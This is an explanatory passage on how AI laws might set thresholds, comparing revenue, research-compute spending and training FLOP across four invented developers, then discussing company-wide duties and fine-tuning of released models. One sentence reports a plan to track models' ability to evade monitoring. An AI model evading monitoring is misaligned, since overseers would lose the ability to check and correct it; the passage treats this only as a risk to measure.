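Accountants already audit revenue, so a regulator can apply a revenue test without understanding how a company trains its models. But revenue is a poor guide to capability. A revenue threshold would exclude a laboratory with billions from investors and no product, yet include a large retailer that trains a modest model for its own use.

Spending on the final training run has the same weakness as compute, since the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. Total spending on research compute is more stable, because efficient companies tend to spend their savings on more experiments. A threshold of $1 billion a year would have covered OpenAI, which spent $5 billion in 2024, but not MiniMax or Z.ai, which each spent less than $220 million over twelve months. Such a threshold could therefore miss companies that follow the leaders cheaply.

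The table applies several rules to four invented developers. Each rule covers a developer only if it meets every condition listed.

| Developer | Largest model (FLOP) | Annual revenue | Annual research compute | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁵ and revenue over $500 million | Research compute over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient large company | 6 × 10²⁵ | $10 billion | $5 billion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
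| Start-up | 2 × 10²⁵ | $20 million | $100 million | No | Yes | No | No |
| Well-funded laboratory with no product | 8 × 10²⁵ | none | $2 billion | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Large company with a very efficient model | 5 × 10²⁴ | $10 billion | $5 billion | No | No | No | Yes |

Adding a revenue condition to a compute threshold can only shrink the group it covers. The condition exempts the start-up, but it also exempts the well-funded laboratory and does nothing about the very efficient model. To cover that model, a law would have to apply to any developer that meets either test. A rule for companies that train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP or spend more than $1 billion a year on research compute would cover three of the four and exempt the start-up.

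#### Rules for companies

A law could also place duties on a company as a whole, regardless of the size of each model. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind note that this avoids having to define exactly which compute counts. Company-wide duties would also cover internal models and experiments, which a report on one released model leaves out.

Research compute is a particularly important omission. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from METR's estimate that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. He argues that the share is below half once the growth in research compute is taken into account. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to:

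(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In the equation Tadepalli uses, doubling research compute alone makes progress about 37% faster, and doubling labour (including work by AI) alone makes it about 46% faster. He concludes that this favours rules that restrict research compute. The percentages depend on assumed exponents, although he says his main conclusion doesn't depend on this particular equation. If he is even roughly right, a company could speed up AI development a great deal without changing the training compute it reports for its models.

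Anthropic's McCandlish wants regulation to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of single training runs. oaoage reports that the company plans to track overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others.

How far AI speeds up a company's work is much harder to measure than FLOP. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its assessment, but found that much of the evidence Anthropic later removed from the published version had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to combine it. A regulator could check a compute total with simple arithmetic and a few records, but would need experienced researchers to judge the speed-up.

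Rules for large companies also don't cover small groups that modify those companies' models. Once a developer has released a model's parameters, a small group can download them, add its own reinforcement learning and tools, and use the result without reaching a spending or revenue threshold. If the extra training takes 10²³ FLOP, it won't reach a compute threshold either. Only someone who tests the modified model, or investigates after it causes harm, is likely to find out what it can do.
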